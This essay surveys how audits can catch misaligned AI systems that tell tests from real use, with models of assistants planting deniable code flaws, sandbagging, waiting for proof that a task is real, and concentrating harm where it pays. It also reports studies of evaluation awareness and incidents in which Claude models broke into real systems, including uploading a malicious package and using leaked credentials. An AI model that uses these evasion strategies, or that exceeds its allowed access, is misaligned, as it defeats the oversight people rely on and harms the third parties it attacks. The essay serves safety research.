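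Chen and colleagues focus on the opposite case, in which the AI would rather stay unreleased than do honest work (u is negative). The AI then has a reason to pass the audit only if it expects to misbehave at some minimum rate afterwards. Adding tests can't make it misbehave less often than that, so enough tests will catch it.

| Gain from an honest task | Power, 1,000 tests | Flaws if released | Power, 10,000 tests | Flaws if released |
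|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0% | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| 0.0005 | 39% | 5 | 0% | 0 |
| 0 | 63% | 10 | 63% | 1 |
| −0.001 | 86% | 20 | 99.998% | 11 |
| −0.01 | 99.998% | 109 | almost 100% | 100 |

*A planted flaw is worth 1 to the assistant. Flaws are the average number in 10,000 real tasks.*

Very small differences in what the assistant wants thus determine whether more tests raise the power of the audit, lower it or have no effect. The auditor is unlikely to know which applies. But low power can be a good sign. In the second row, going from 1,000 tests to 10,000 reduces the power from 39% to zero because the assistant stops planting flaws. The company would still have released a misaligned assistant, which could start planting flaws if it later learned to recognise real use.

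Chen and colleagues distinguish two benefits of testing: *screening*, which catches misaligned systems before release, and *disciplining*, which makes those that are released behave better. A company that can tolerate some failures may prefer disciplining. Suppose an AI gains 4 from misbehaving in a task and loses 1 from behaving well. It would accept release as long as it didn't have to behave well more than 80% of the time. The company could announce that it will release any AI that behaves well in just under 80% of its tests. If there are enough tests, the AI can behave well slightly more often than required and almost certainly pass. This policy makes sense for a task where the gains from four successes outweigh the harm from one failure, but it makes little sense when a failure is a planted security flaw.

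The company must also be able to commit to the rule. If the company would gain from releasing even a misaligned AI, it has no reason to hold back an AI that fails the tests. The AI can foresee this, so it has no reason to behave. Screening doesn't have this problem, because a company that has caught a misaligned AI doesn't want to release it.

Instead of wiping the AI's memory, the company could hide the number of tests. It could draw a number from 0 to 999 at random, run that many tests and then switch to a real task without telling the AI. An AI that gains 4 from misbehaving and loses 1 from behaving well does best to misbehave on the first task, in case it is real. The company catches it unless the number drawn was zero, which has a probability of 1 in 1,000. But the company has to keep its word and release the AI untested if it draws zero. Chen and colleagues prove that without this commitment,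 testing an AI with a full memory is no better than deciding from the initial probability of misalignment. With imperfect recall, screening works even if the company can change its mind.

### Flaws that look like honest mistakes

In their main calculation, Kovařík and colleagues assume that a single flaw proves misalignment. The following figures extend their model to deniable flaws and are not from their paper.

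Suppose that honest assistants leave flaws in 1% of programs and that the company accepts a 5% rate of false alarms. It flags an assistant whose flaw count is more than 1.645 standard deviations above the honest average. A dishonest assistant adds deliberate flaws that raise its expected count by x standard deviations. It then passes with probability Φ(1.645 − x), where Φ(z) is the probability that a normally distributed quantity is less than z standard deviations above its mean. If the assistant gains nothing from honest work, it chooses x to maximise

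x × Φ(1.645 − x).

The best choice is an x of about 1.46, which gives the assistant a 57% chance of passing. The audit's power is therefore about 43%, whatever the number of tests. After a pass, the company's estimate of the probability that the assistant is misaligned falls only from 50% to 38%.

The standard deviation depends on the number of tests, N. As a share of all programs, it is √(0.01 × 0.99/N), so the excess rate of flaws that the assistant can introduce without likely being detected falls in proportion to 1/√N rather than 1/N.

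| Tests | Unmistakable flaws in 10,000 uses | Deniable flaws in 10,000 uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 46 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 15 |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 4.6 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.01 | 1.5 |

*The figures are for an assistant that has passed the audit and gains nothing from honest work. The right-hand column leaves out honest mistakes, which add about 100.*

The normal curve is a rough approximation at 1,000 tests, where an honest assistant makes only about ten mistakes. An exact calculation gives slightly more than 50 deliberate flaws instead of 46.

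Hiding flaws among honest mistakes therefore helps the assistant more as the audit gets larger. The assistant can plant about five times as many deniable flaws as unmistakable ones after 1,000 tests, and 46 times as many after 100,000. The auditor can raise the maximum power slightly by accepting more false alarms. A false alarm rate of 10% gives a power of about 49% and allows 40 deliberate flaws after 1,000 tests, while a rate of 1% gives about 33% and allows 59.

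Deniable flaws also make it harder to keep the assistant completely honest. With 1,000 tests, it stops planting them only if it values doing a task honestly at least about 3% as much as planting a flaw, compared with 0.1% for unmistakable flaws. The first few deniable flaws hardly change its chance of passing, so it needs a stronger reason not to plant them.

### Clues about whether a task is real

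An AI that can't recognise tests with certainty may still notice clues about whether it is in one. Chen and colleagues prove that these clues can't help an AI that dislikes honest work escape detection if every clue it could see in real use also turns up regularly in tests. Such an AI must misbehave after at least one kind of clue, because otherwise release would be worse for it than staying unreleased. If that clue keeps appearing in tests, the AI will eventually misbehave in one.

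This can take many tests if the clues are accurate. In the earlier example, where the AI gains 4 from misbehaving and loses 1 from behaving well, ten tests are enough to catch it with 95% probability if it has no clues. If every task instead carries a sign marking it as a test or real, and the sign is right 90% of the time, the auditor needs about 90 tests, according to Chen and colleagues' formula for the AI's best response. If the sign is right 99% of the time, the auditor needs about 990. The AI behaves perfectly whenever the sign points to a test, so the auditor learns only from the tests with misleading signs.

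If an assistant is indifferent to honest work, clues about which tasks are real don't change the 63% ceiling, but they let it do more harm. It plants flaws only when a sign marks the task as real, and few tests carry that sign. After 1,000 tests, an assistant whose sign is right 90% of the time can plant about 90 flaws in 10,000 uses at the same risk of being caught as one that plants 10 without a sign. If the sign is right 99% of the time, it can plant about 990.

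The guarantee no longer holds if some clues appear only in real use. Chen and colleagues analyse an AI that usually sees nothing informative but sometimes sees proof of where it is. Let t be the share of tests that reveal themselves and q the share of real tasks that do. The AI behaves well in the revealed tests and misbehaves in the revealed real tasks. If it is indifferent to honest work, the share of unclear tasks in which it should behave well is

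N / ((N + 1)(1 − q)) − t / ((N + 1)(1 − t)),

or the nearest value between 0 and 1 if the result falls outside that range.

When q is large, this share reaches 1, and we have the case described earlier, in which the AI waits for proof that a task is real and further tests are useless. Kovařík and colleagues call this waiting for a green flag. But waiting is not always worthwhile for an AI that loses by working honestly. If q were below 20%, the AI that gains 4 and loses 1 would lose more by behaving in the unclear tasks than it gained by misbehaving in the revealed ones. It would therefore have to misbehave in some unclear tasks too, and enough tests would catch it.

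A large t has the opposite effect, and the AI treats the lack of proof as a "yellow flag". Suppose that the AI can recognise 9,999 tests in 10,000 but can never confirm that a task is real. With 1,000 tests, it misbehaves in every unclear task, and so in every real one. The audit catches it only if it fails to recognise at least one of the 1,000 tests, so the power is just under 10%. More tests help a great deal here, and 10,000 of them raise the power to 63%. With 100,000 tests, the power is still 63%, but the AI misbehaves in only a tenth of its real tasks.

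### Harm that the tests do not measure

Tests that an AI cannot recognise restrain only the misbehaviour that the auditor can detect. Kovařík and colleagues add a third option to their model, called *pretend*, which is the action that best serves a misaligned assistant without any risk of detection. For example, the assistant might write code that passes every check but makes a later attack easier. If the assistant prefers this to honest work, it never does honest work and chooses only between pretending and planting detectable flaws.

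Pretending then replaces honest work in the formula for p. Suppose each act of pretending is worth 0.2% of a detectable flaw to the assistant. With 100 tests, the assistant still plants a detectable flaw in about 0.8% of tasks, and the company catches the assistant 55% of the time. With 1,000 tests, it pretends in every task and always passes. Over 10,000 uses, pretending is worth as much to the assistant as 20 detectable flaws, and more tests cannot reduce that. For this reason, Kovařík and colleagues warn against concluding from the simpler model that enough tests can make the harm as small as the company likes.

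The tests also limit how many flaws the AI plants, but not how serious they are. Tewolde and colleagues extend the model to AIs that work in several scenarios, such as a self-driving car that an auditor tests in the city, on the highway, off-road and in bad weather. They note that an AI may never misbehave in one scenario so that it can misbehave in another after its release. For example, suppose that 1% of a coding assistant's tasks, in tests as well as in use, concern government systems, and that it values a flaw there 100 times as much as any other. A flaw in an ordinary program carries the same risk of detection for a hundredth of the gain, so the assistant plants flaws only in the government tasks, in about one in ten of them. The test's power is still 63% and the assistant still plants about 10 flaws in 10,000 uses, but all of them are in government systems.

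Chen and colleagues list three conditions that a task should meet for a company to use their scheme. The company must be able to simulate the task well, the AI must care about the result only in real use, and the company must be able to judge how well the AI did in the test. A mathematical proof is easy to judge, but a business plan that takes years to play out is not. Chen and colleagues suspect that the most economically valuable tasks are often the hardest to simulate and judge. *Friend or Foe* (2025) proposes a complementary approach that doesn't rely on detection, in which the designer bounds the damage a possibly misaligned AI can do by limiting what it knows and decides.

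### Underperforming to win release

A misaligned AI may need to hide its abilities as well as its intentions. In *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026) study a developer who decides how much freedom to give an AI based on a capability test. In their model, a capable AI can act as if it were weak, but not the reverse.

An AI gains from sandbagging only if a lower score brings it more freedom. Suppose a developer wants to let a weak, fairly trustworthy assistant spend up to $800 per task but limit a stronger, less trustworthy one to $600. The stronger assistant will underperform to get the higher limit. Bergemann and colleagues prove that if more capable AIs are always at least as biased against the developer's goals as less capable ones, the developer can do no better than set a single limit for all of them, so the test doesn't help. If more capable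 AIs are less biased, the developer can set higher limits for higher scores. No AI then gains by underperforming, and the developer does as well as if it knew each AI's abilities and bias.

*Sandbagging in a Simple Survival Bandit Problem* (Dyer, Jarne Ornia and colleagues, 2025) examines whether an auditor can detect sandbagging from test scores alone. In its model, an AI answers 50 test questions about dangerous tasks, and each answer scores from 0 (completely safe) to 90 (extremely dangerous). The AI has five ways of answering, with average scores from 2.4 to 78.4. It knows that it is being tested, but it is rewarded for high scores even during the test. If its total score reaches a threshold, the auditor removes it and it loses everything it has gained. Otherwise, it can act freely for a number of further rounds.

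The AI's best strategy is to sandbag. With a threshold of 1,000, which allows at most 11 extremely dangerous answers, it answers as dangerously as it can for the first five to ten questions and then becomes more careful. With a threshold of 200, it switches much sooner to the safest way of answering.

Dyer and colleagues then compare this AI with an incompetent one that always answers in the safest way. They choose between the two using the ratio of how likely each would be to produce the observed scores. They simulated 10,000 sets of scores for each kind of AI. Sandbagging is their null hypothesis, so their "power" is the chance of correctly identifying an incompetent AI. The same results show how well the test detects sandbagging.

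With a threshold of 500, the test separated the two almost perfectly, even when the AI could expect 10^200 free rounds. With thresholds of 200 and 100, it became less reliable as the number of free rounds grew. At a threshold of 100, it was almost useless when there were enough free rounds, although the paper is inconsistent about whether 100 rounds are enough.

The threshold matters so much because it determines how dangerous the AI's answers can be without it being removed. An AI that values its release above everything else gives the safest answers until it can no longer reach the threshold, whatever it does. Over 50 questions, the safest answers score about 120 points in total on average. With a threshold of 500, this leaves room for about four extremely dangerous answers at the end, which expose the AI. With a threshold of 100, there is almost never any room, so the AI behaves like an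 incompetent one. Such a strict threshold would also remove more than half of the AIs that really are incompetent.

Dyer and colleagues suggest keeping the AI from learning how strict the threshold is or how long it will be free afterwards. They acknowledge that an AI might foresee the statistical test for sandbagging and sandbag more subtly. In their simulations, the AI responds to the threshold but not to this test. If the auditor also removed every AI that failed the test, an AI with 10^200 free rounds ahead of it would lose almost nothing by giving up its last four dangerous answers, and the near-perfect detection at a threshold of 500 would disappear.

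## Evidence on whether AI systems can tell tests from real use

Since 2025, researchers have measured evaluation awareness in dozens of AI systems. They often use the term loosely to mean the recognition rate s, deployment awareness, or how much an AI changes its behaviour once it recognises a test. An AI that recognises a test but doesn't change its behaviour does the auditor no harm. Most studies measure something close to one of these quantities and provide little evidence about the others.

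### Sorting transcripts into tests and real use

The simplest experiment is to show a model the transcript of an earlier conversation and ask whether it came from a test. Needham, Edkins and colleagues did this in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), using nine leading models and 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. They scored each model by *AUROC*, the probability that it rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect sorting. According to *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), the best results were 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts of agents, which use tools over many steps.

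Li and colleagues ran a new version with 12 newer models. Their collection has 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use. The tests include some that developers report in *system cards*, the safety documents they publish with new models. For each model, the researchers chose the combination of up to five questions, from a list of 20, that best separated tests from real use on a fifth of the data. A transcript's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test. AUROC ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest model in each of the three commercial families had the highest AUROC, so models released since then may well do better.

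People also make mistakes when telling tests from real use. Nayan, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, cite a human score of 0.819 from Needham's study. They tested 37 open-weight models with at most 32 billion parameters on 500 of Needham's chat transcripts. The best model scored 0.714, and 13 of the 37 could not reliably beat chance. Training a model to follow instructions raised its score by 0.05 to 0.17, while a tenfold increase in size added only about 0.07. Opus 4.6 scored 0.89 on different transcripts, so its score doesn't show that it is better than people at this task.

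An AUROC of 0.89 describes how well a model ranks transcripts, and does not mean that the model recognises 89% of tests. The share it recognises, s, also depends on how test-like a task must look before the model treats it as a test. If that threshold is lower, the model will recognise more tests but will also mistake more real tasks for tests.

| Real tasks mistaken for tests | Tests recognised, AUROC 0.76 | Tests recognised, AUROC 0.89 | Tests recognised, AUROC 0.95 |
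|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 84% | 96% | 99% |
| 10% | 39% | 67% | 85% |
| 1% | 9% | 28% | 50% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 9% | 22% |

*These figures follow from the assumption of two normal curves and are not measurements.*

The same AUROC of 0.89 is therefore compatible with a recognition rate of 9% or 96%. The table also applies to deployment awareness, with the roles of tests and real use swapped. At an AUROC of 0.89, an AI that mistakes only one test in 1,000 for real use would correctly identify 9% of its real tasks. An AI that waits for safe opportunities to misbehave could get by with identifying far fewer, but its success would then depend on the outer edges of the two curves, where a few conclusive clues can matter more than the AUROC.

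A model asked to look for signs of a test may also notice more than one busy with a task, so Li and colleagues treat their scores as an upper bound on what models would notice unprompted. This bound holds only if the models answer honestly, which neither Li and colleagues nor earlier researchers had tested. A model could hide the ability by giving wrong answers.

Asking can also make a model more suspicious. In another of Li and colleagues' experiments, six models judged real coding sessions, and about half of their answers wrongly pointed to a test. If suspicion rises equally for tests and real use, s changes but AUROC doesn't. The answers also depend on how the question is worded. At most 5% of GPT-5.4's answers pointed to a test when the researchers asked about the likely motive behind transcripts from two benchmarks, but more than 89% did when they asked where the same transcripts came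 from. The models also responded to the style of the AI in the transcript. All six rated sessions with Claude Opus 4.5 as the most realistic, and the identity of the AI explained 11% of the variation in scores for real sessions, where it should have explained none.

Smaller models that seem to recognise tests are often responding to format. Nayan and colleagues used 5,733 prompts in which both tests and real requests appear in benchmark format and in casual format. On these prompts, the best AUROC fell to 0.622. An instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters dropped from 0.676 to 0.508 because it labelled almost everything in benchmark format as a test. An auditor could make such a model recognise fewer tests just by rewording them. The experiment did not include the strongest commercial models, which may be able to use much more than format.

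### Noticing a test without being asked

Models that reason in writing sometimes remark that they may be being tested. Among the counts Li and colleagues list, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in up to a third of runs in one set of tests for scheming, and the rate rose from 20% to 80% over the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) cites a rate of about 9% for Claude Opus 4.7 in one alignment test. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5 describes such remarks as significantly more common than in earlier models. These counts come from different tests, so they don't form a trend, and none of them measures how often models recognize audits in general.

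Estimates of test awareness based on what models write may also be far too low, since a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examines 3,000 samples from each of six models. In all six, a simple classifier could separate test prompts from real ones using the model's internal activations, yet more than 93.9% of the samples contained no sign of awareness in the text. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that evaluation awareness in Claude Mythos 5 was significant and "not always verbalized". Vishwarupe and colleagues add that training can suppress remarks about being tested without removing whatever causes them.

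Classifiers that read activations can overstate a model's ability to tell tests from real use, because they can detect information that the model doesn't use. Nayan and colleagues also cite work by Devbunova (2026) in which classifiers trained on benchmark questions and ordinary chats mostly picked up differences in format. Their own classifier, however, still had an AUROC of at least 0.98 after they reworded the prompts in a way that cut the accuracy of Gemma 2's answers from 57.5% to 33.8%. The activations evidently contained information beyond surface wording that the model's answers did not reflect.

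Anthropic has tried to interpret activations more directly with *natural language autoencoders*, which turn them into short descriptions in English. Vishwarupe and colleagues report that these descriptions indicated that the model recognised a test in about 26% of problems from SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, and in 16% of cases in a test of destructive coding. The figure was under 1% for real conversations whose users had agreed to the analysis. These are probably the closest published numbers to a recognition rate in ordinary operation. If a coding assistant recognised 26% of tests and passed them all, an auditor would need about a third more tests to catch unmistakable flaws. But the descriptions are sometimes wrong, and nobody measured whether the model behaved differently in the tests it seemed to recognise.

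The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 includes a measure of whether the model recognises a test and acts on that recognition. An AI investigator examines the model's activations in each transcript of an automated audit, and a judge scores the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this influenced a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of transcripts reached that level for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

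This is almost the definition of s, except that s counts only tests the AI passes because it recognises them. As cheema objects, the system card hardly estimates whether awareness made the model's behaviour better or worse, or by how much. The 43% could include tests in which the model behaved worse because it concluded that nothing real was at stake.

### What models do once they recognise a test

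Researchers can test whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour by raising or suppressing that recognition. OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, did this in 2025 with models they had trained not to scheme. The training had reduced covert behaviour in tests, but it had also made the models more aware of their situation. Covert behaviour rose when the researchers suppressed reasoning about being tested and fell when they introduced it. Vishwarupe and colleagues conclude that at least part of the apparent improvement came from awareness. The experiment establishes the direction of the effect in tests, but suppressing that reasoning does not make a test the same as real use.

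*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a much smaller experiment using a *honeypot*, a task designed to offer a tempting shortcut. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% after peralice added one line describing the environment as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line made little difference to the model's predecessor, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it.

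On these figures, telling Fable 5.2 about the test removed about four fifths of its cheating. The effect of recognition could be larger, because the model may already have recognised the honeypot in some runs without the line, or smaller, because a line about measuring behaviour may work as a hint to behave well. Fable 5.2 almost never cheated in most of the other honeypots that peralice tried, but it did cheat on an ordinary programming task with exploitable flaws in its scoring. A clean record on honeypots may therefore be weak evidence of honesty elsewhere. However, peralice spent only a couple of days on the work and calls it very tentative.

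Older and smaller models complied with fewer harmful requests when told that a grader would assess the response, but also when told that the situation was real. Nayan and colleagues gave 35 of these models 200 harmful requests with different introductions. On average, the models complied with 18.0% of the plain requests, 13.2% of those that mentioned a grader, and 12.2% of those that described the situation as real. An auditor who compared only the plain and graded requests would have missed the last result and concluded that observation makes these models safer.

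Artificial-looking tests can also make a model seem less safe than it is. Describing the situation as hypothetical raised compliance by 30 percentage points in Qwen2 7B. In a comparison of 2,587 matched pairs of prompts, a small DeepSeek model refused outright 16.5% of the time when the task was real and 10.7% when it was hypothetical, although most of the lost refusals became ambiguous answers rather than compliance. Nayan and colleagues then changed the activations of Llama 3.1 8B. Pushing the activations towards the pattern for tests made harmful requests more likely to succeed, and pushing them towards the pattern for real use had the opposite effect, with shifts of up to 7.5 points. Random changes of the same size had no such effect.

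If a single ability produced both recognition and changed behaviour, models that scored high on one would tend to score high on the other. Nayan and colleagues compared six measures across their models and found a significant correlation in only one of the 15 pairs. Models that were better at sorting transcripts tended to be less affected by how a harmful request was introduced (rank correlation −0.79), and differences in model size did not explain this. A high classification score alone is therefore no reason to expect a large gap between behaviour in tests and in real use. But this relation may differ in more capable models, and the contrast between Fable 5.1 and 5.2 suggests that it can change from one version to the next.

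### Real systems taken for simulations

An AI can also mistake real use for a test. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic examined four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during security exercises. In these exercises, built by an outside partner, a model has to hack a fictional target to find a secret piece of text. The prompts ruled out internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. In its first report, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic largely accepted the models' account that they had taken the internet for a simulation, but it found reasons to doubt that account in the later analysis.

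The most serious case involved Claude Mythos 5, which uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for most Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and one of them leaked credentials that the model used to enter a security company's database. Anthropic later showed each piece of output the model had received, without context, to fresh copies of the same model. The copies judged that 79% came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly identified signs that the systems were real in only about 1% of cases. It had treated the output as part of the simulation in 72% of cases and had not addressed whether it was real in the other 27%.

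Both figures concern deployment awareness, and they show how much it can depend on the circumstances. The fresh copies had no task to finish, and nobody had told them that they were in a simulation. But 79% is an incomplete measure of the ability, because a model that called everything real would score 100%. One would also need to know how often the copies mistake simulated output for real output.

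Recognising that a target might be real also had little effect on what Mythos 5 did. Anthropic replayed the moment before the model committed to the PyPI plan and added signs that the internet was real. The model mentioned this possibility more often, rising from about 11% of replays to 88%, but still acted outside the exercise in about 45% of replays, as before. When Anthropic told the model outright that the host was on the public internet, it dropped the original plan, and in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated way to upload the package instead.

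An unreleased research model ran a series of checks on its internet connection to find out where it was, and concluded that it was using a replica of the entire internet. Fresh copies of the model judged 66% of the evidence from those checks to be signs of a real system, while the model had judged only 31% that way in the original run. The model stopped its attack when it later recognised a real company, but it did so in only 5.5% of replays from that point.

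Claude Opus 4.7 correctly recognised its target as a real company but assumed that the company had agreed to take part. More evidence that the company was real hardly changed how often the model accessed the company's systems (69% of replays without the evidence and 67% with it). A notice that access was not permitted reduced this to 23%, and a more forceful instruction reduced it to zero. An auditor who measured only this model's deployment awareness would have missed that its behaviour depended mainly on whether it had permission.

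The arguments about strategic AI concern systems that behave well because they suspect a test, but in these incidents the models used the belief that the target was simulated, or part of the exercise, as an excuse for behaving badly. Tests could overstate how often such a model misbehaves in real use if it reliably recognises real use, but these models did not. The incidents are weaker evidence about an AI that looks for real use to exploit it. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment and no goal beyond the assigned task, so these models had little reason to look for proof that their surroundings were real, and the task gave them a reason to dismiss such proof. Anthropic also suggests that models may tend to assume a simulation because so many of their training environments are simulated.

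Anthropic then built a simulated version of the exercise to compare its models. Out of 150 runs, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82%, against 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for the newer Mythos 5.1. In every harmful run, the model correctly treated at least part of the situation as fake. The newer models are clearly less reckless in a simulation, but these runs can't show how they would behave in a situation they believed was real.

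### Measuring the gap between tests and real use

An auditor ultimately wants to compare how a model behaves on the same tasks in tests and in real use. Vishwarupe and colleagues call the difference between a behaviour's rates in the two settings the *evaluation differential*. An average over both settings cannot reveal this difference. If half the tasks are tests, a model that behaves well in every test and never in real use has the same average as one that behaves well half the time in both. In one of their examples, a model schemes in 5% of tests, which seems well within the 10% limit for real use. If scheming is 20 percentage points more common in real use than in tests, the real-use rate is 25%, far above the limit.

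Outside auditors could estimate the differential without access to a model's internals, but they would need a convincing imitation of real use. If the model recognises the imitation as another test, the auditor will find no gap between the two rates. Vishwarupe and colleagues would check the imitation by asking people to tell the two sets of tasks apart, though they accept that a model may notice cues that people miss. When nobody can construct a credible imitation, they would treat the gap as unknown and weaken the safety claim. This is more cautious than the usual practice of accepting a test score until someone finds a reason to doubt it.

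To imitate real use, Williams and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) remove the last reply from a real conversation and have the model under test write a new one. Li and colleagues found that the rest of the conversation contains traces of the original model. Even after they regenerated the last nine messages, that model's identity still influenced how test-like the conversation seemed. They recommend using conversations with models from the same family, but a developer has no real conversations with a new model before its release and has to rely on those with its predecessors.

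In *Defeat Devices in AI Systems*, Ferrara (2026) borrows the term "defeat device" from Volkswagen's emissions software and applies it to any AI system that detects tests, secretly changes its behaviour and scores better as a result. All three conditions must hold, so studies that only ask models to sort transcripts into tests and real use can't identify a defeat device. Ferrara proposes varying one kind of cue at a time, such as the format of the prompt, the apparent identity of the user or signs of monitoring, and looking for an abrupt change in behaviour. Such a change would show the auditor which cue to remove. The method could miss a model that combines many cues that each have little effect alone. Ferrara also expects that some systems will eventually detect the probing.

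Aonzo, Francillon and colleagues (2026), in *Evasive Intelligence*, draw on the study of malware, which often stays dormant when it detects an analyst's equipment. They propose running the same tasks with several versions of the surrounding software and reporting the worst result. This protects against a model that recognises only some of the versions, but the worst result may also be high by chance. If a model misbehaves in 5% of runs regardless of the version, the worst of ten versions with 100 runs each will typically show a rate of 8% or 9%. An auditor should therefore repeat the test on the worst version before concluding that the model behaves differently with it.

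Aonzo and colleagues also recommend *shadow executions*, in which an AI works with realistic systems that block irreversible actions, and the auditor compares its behaviour there with its behaviour in standard tests. Of these proposals, this one comes closest to observing real use. Researchers at West Virginia University exposed Volkswagen in a similar way, by measuring emissions on the road. But a car can't detect a measuring device attached to its exhaust, whereas an AI may notice that its actions have no lasting effect. The auditor has found a gap if the AI behaves worse in the shadow execution than in the standard tests, but equally good behaviour in both may mean that the AI recognised both as tests.

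## Whether an AI responds to an audit the way people do

People and AI systems respond to audits in similar ways, but most of the methods that keep people honest don't work on an AI. A taxpayer, a drug company and a language model may each improve whatever the auditor measures and neglect the rest. But a drug company can decide not to apply for approval and a taxpayer can lose money, while an AI system doesn't choose to be tested and owns nothing, so an auditor has fewer ways to change its incentives. However, an auditor can put an AI in the same situation 300 times with one fact changed, which nobody can do with a taxpayer.

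### How people and firms respond

Volkswagen's emissions software recognised laboratory tests, so the evidence against the company had to come from outside the laboratory. In a study published in 2014, researchers at West Virginia University fitted portable measuring equipment to three diesel cars and drove them on ordinary American roads. The two Volkswagens emitted up to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, while the third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit. Volkswagen offered technical explanations for more than a year, then admitted to the software in September 2015, after US regulators refused to approve its next diesel models.

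Testing three cars was enough because the researchers used a different kind of test and the excess emissions were far too large to be chance. The cars polluted by default, so any measurement outside the laboratory would have detected the excess. The same method should work on an AI that misbehaves by default, but not on one that misbehaves only once it has proof that its situation is real.

Individuals can be subtler than Volkswagen was. In peer assessment, students or job applicants judge each other's work, and each can gain by marking down the others. If they give scores, a reviewer who cares only about winning does best to give everyone the lowest score, which an auditor can detect by comparing the scores with honest ones. But as Stelmakh, Shah and Singh point out in *Catch Me if I Can* (2020), some reviewers seem to lower the scores of strong work and raise those of weak work. The overall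 distribution of scores can then stay the same, and if it does, a test that uses only this distribution has no power at any sample size.

Stelmakh and colleagues therefore test for the motive. In their setting, each reviewer ranks a few randomly assigned works, and the null hypothesis is that the ranking doesn't depend on the reviewer's own submission, as it wouldn't if the reviewer were honest. A strategic reviewer would take their own work into account, because the best way to manipulate a ranking depends on how that work compares with the others. The test checks whether reviewers' rankings help their own work more than chance would explain. It requires few assumptions about how people cheat and has a guaranteed limit on false alarms. To measure its power, the researchers ran an experiment that gave participants a reason to manipulate the rankings. They applied the test to the participants'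 answers and to simulations based on them, and report that its power was strong.

The test evaluates all the reviewers together, so it can show that someone is gaming the ranking but not who. This would matter less if every reviewer were a copy of the same AI system, because any gaming would have to come from that system.

AI developers can also game audits of their systems. *Differentially Private Auditing Under Strategic Response* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) models a regulator who receives only noisy statistics about the harm an AI system does, because exact figures could expose the people in the data. The regulator must divide a limited amount of accuracy and follow-up work among the statistics. The developer sees this division and does most of its safety work where the regulator can best detect harm.

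In one example, three kinds of harm each start at a level of 1 before any safety work. If the regulator treats them equally, the developer reduces each to about 0.84. If the regulator concentrates on the first, the developer reduces that one to 0.69 and the others only to 0.95, so total harm rises from 2.51 to 2.59. The regulator may still prefer this result, because the first harm is three times as important as each of the others and the weighted total falls from 4.19 to 3.97. Burnat and Davidson have tested their method only on synthetic data, and they don't claim that anyone runs AI audits this way yet. But the incentive doesn't depend on the AI being strategic, since the developer is the one responding.

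### Making bad applicants stay away

A regulator can sometimes screen out bad products by making the test a bad investment for the companies that sell them. *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a drug company that must pay $10 million for a clinical trial. An effective drug has an 80% chance of passing and an ineffective one has a 5% chance. The null hypothesis in a drug trial is that the drug doesn't work, so this 5% corresponds to an AI audit with 95% power.

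If approval is worth $100 million, a company that knows its drug is ineffective can expect to receive $5 million for the $10 million it spends, so it doesn't apply. Every approved drug is then effective. If approval is worth $1 billion, the same company can expect to receive $50 million, so it applies. With 20 times as many ineffective drugs as effective ones, 56% of the approved drugs would be ineffective. The regulator can deter these companies again by reducing an ineffective drug's chance of passing to 0.5%.

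Companies with ineffective drugs won't run a trial if their chance of passing is less than the cost of the trial divided by the value of approval. This threshold is 1% in the second case. Bates and colleagues extend the rule to licences that allow more profit when the evidence is stronger. They use *e-values*, which are measures of evidence that average at most 1 if the drug is ineffective. If the regulator caps a company's profit, before subtracting the cost of the trial, at that cost times the e-value, a company with an ineffective drug won't make money on average. A $10 million trial with an e-value of 30 would then allow a profit of up to $300 million.

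Strategy increases the sample size needed here, but not by much. Under the usual sample-size formula, a trial with a 0.5% threshold needs about 1.9 times as many patients as one with a 5% threshold to give an effective drug the same 80% chance of passing.

Companies can also choose the size of their trials. Hossain, Chen and Chen (2025) show in *Strategic Hypothesis Testing* that a company with an ineffective drug does best to run the smallest trial allowed, because a larger trial costs more and makes a lucky pass less likely. A looser threshold attracts companies with weaker drugs. It can also make an effective drug less likely to pass, if the company responds by running a smaller trial. A very strict threshold discourages companies with effective drugs that would bring in little revenue, such as drugs for rare diseases. Using public data on three major categories of drugs, Hossain and colleagues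 find that the customary 5% threshold fits the median revenues in their model.

Screening works less well if companies are unsure whether their own products work. Shi, Bates and Wainwright (2024), in *Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents*, show that a company's decision to apply reveals only an upper limit on how doubtful it is about its product. When approval is worth $100 million, a company that maximises its expected profit will apply unless it thinks its drug is more than 93% likely to be ineffective. A drug that passes could therefore still have a 47% chance of being ineffective. A risk-averse company would need to be more confident before applying.

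The applicants in Shi, Wainwright and Bates's *Instance-Adaptive Hypothesis Tests with Heterogeneous Agents* (2025) can choose whether to take a test but can't alter its outcome. An AI system can't refuse the test but may be able to change the result, so screening by cost, as a regulator does with applicants, has no direct influence on it.

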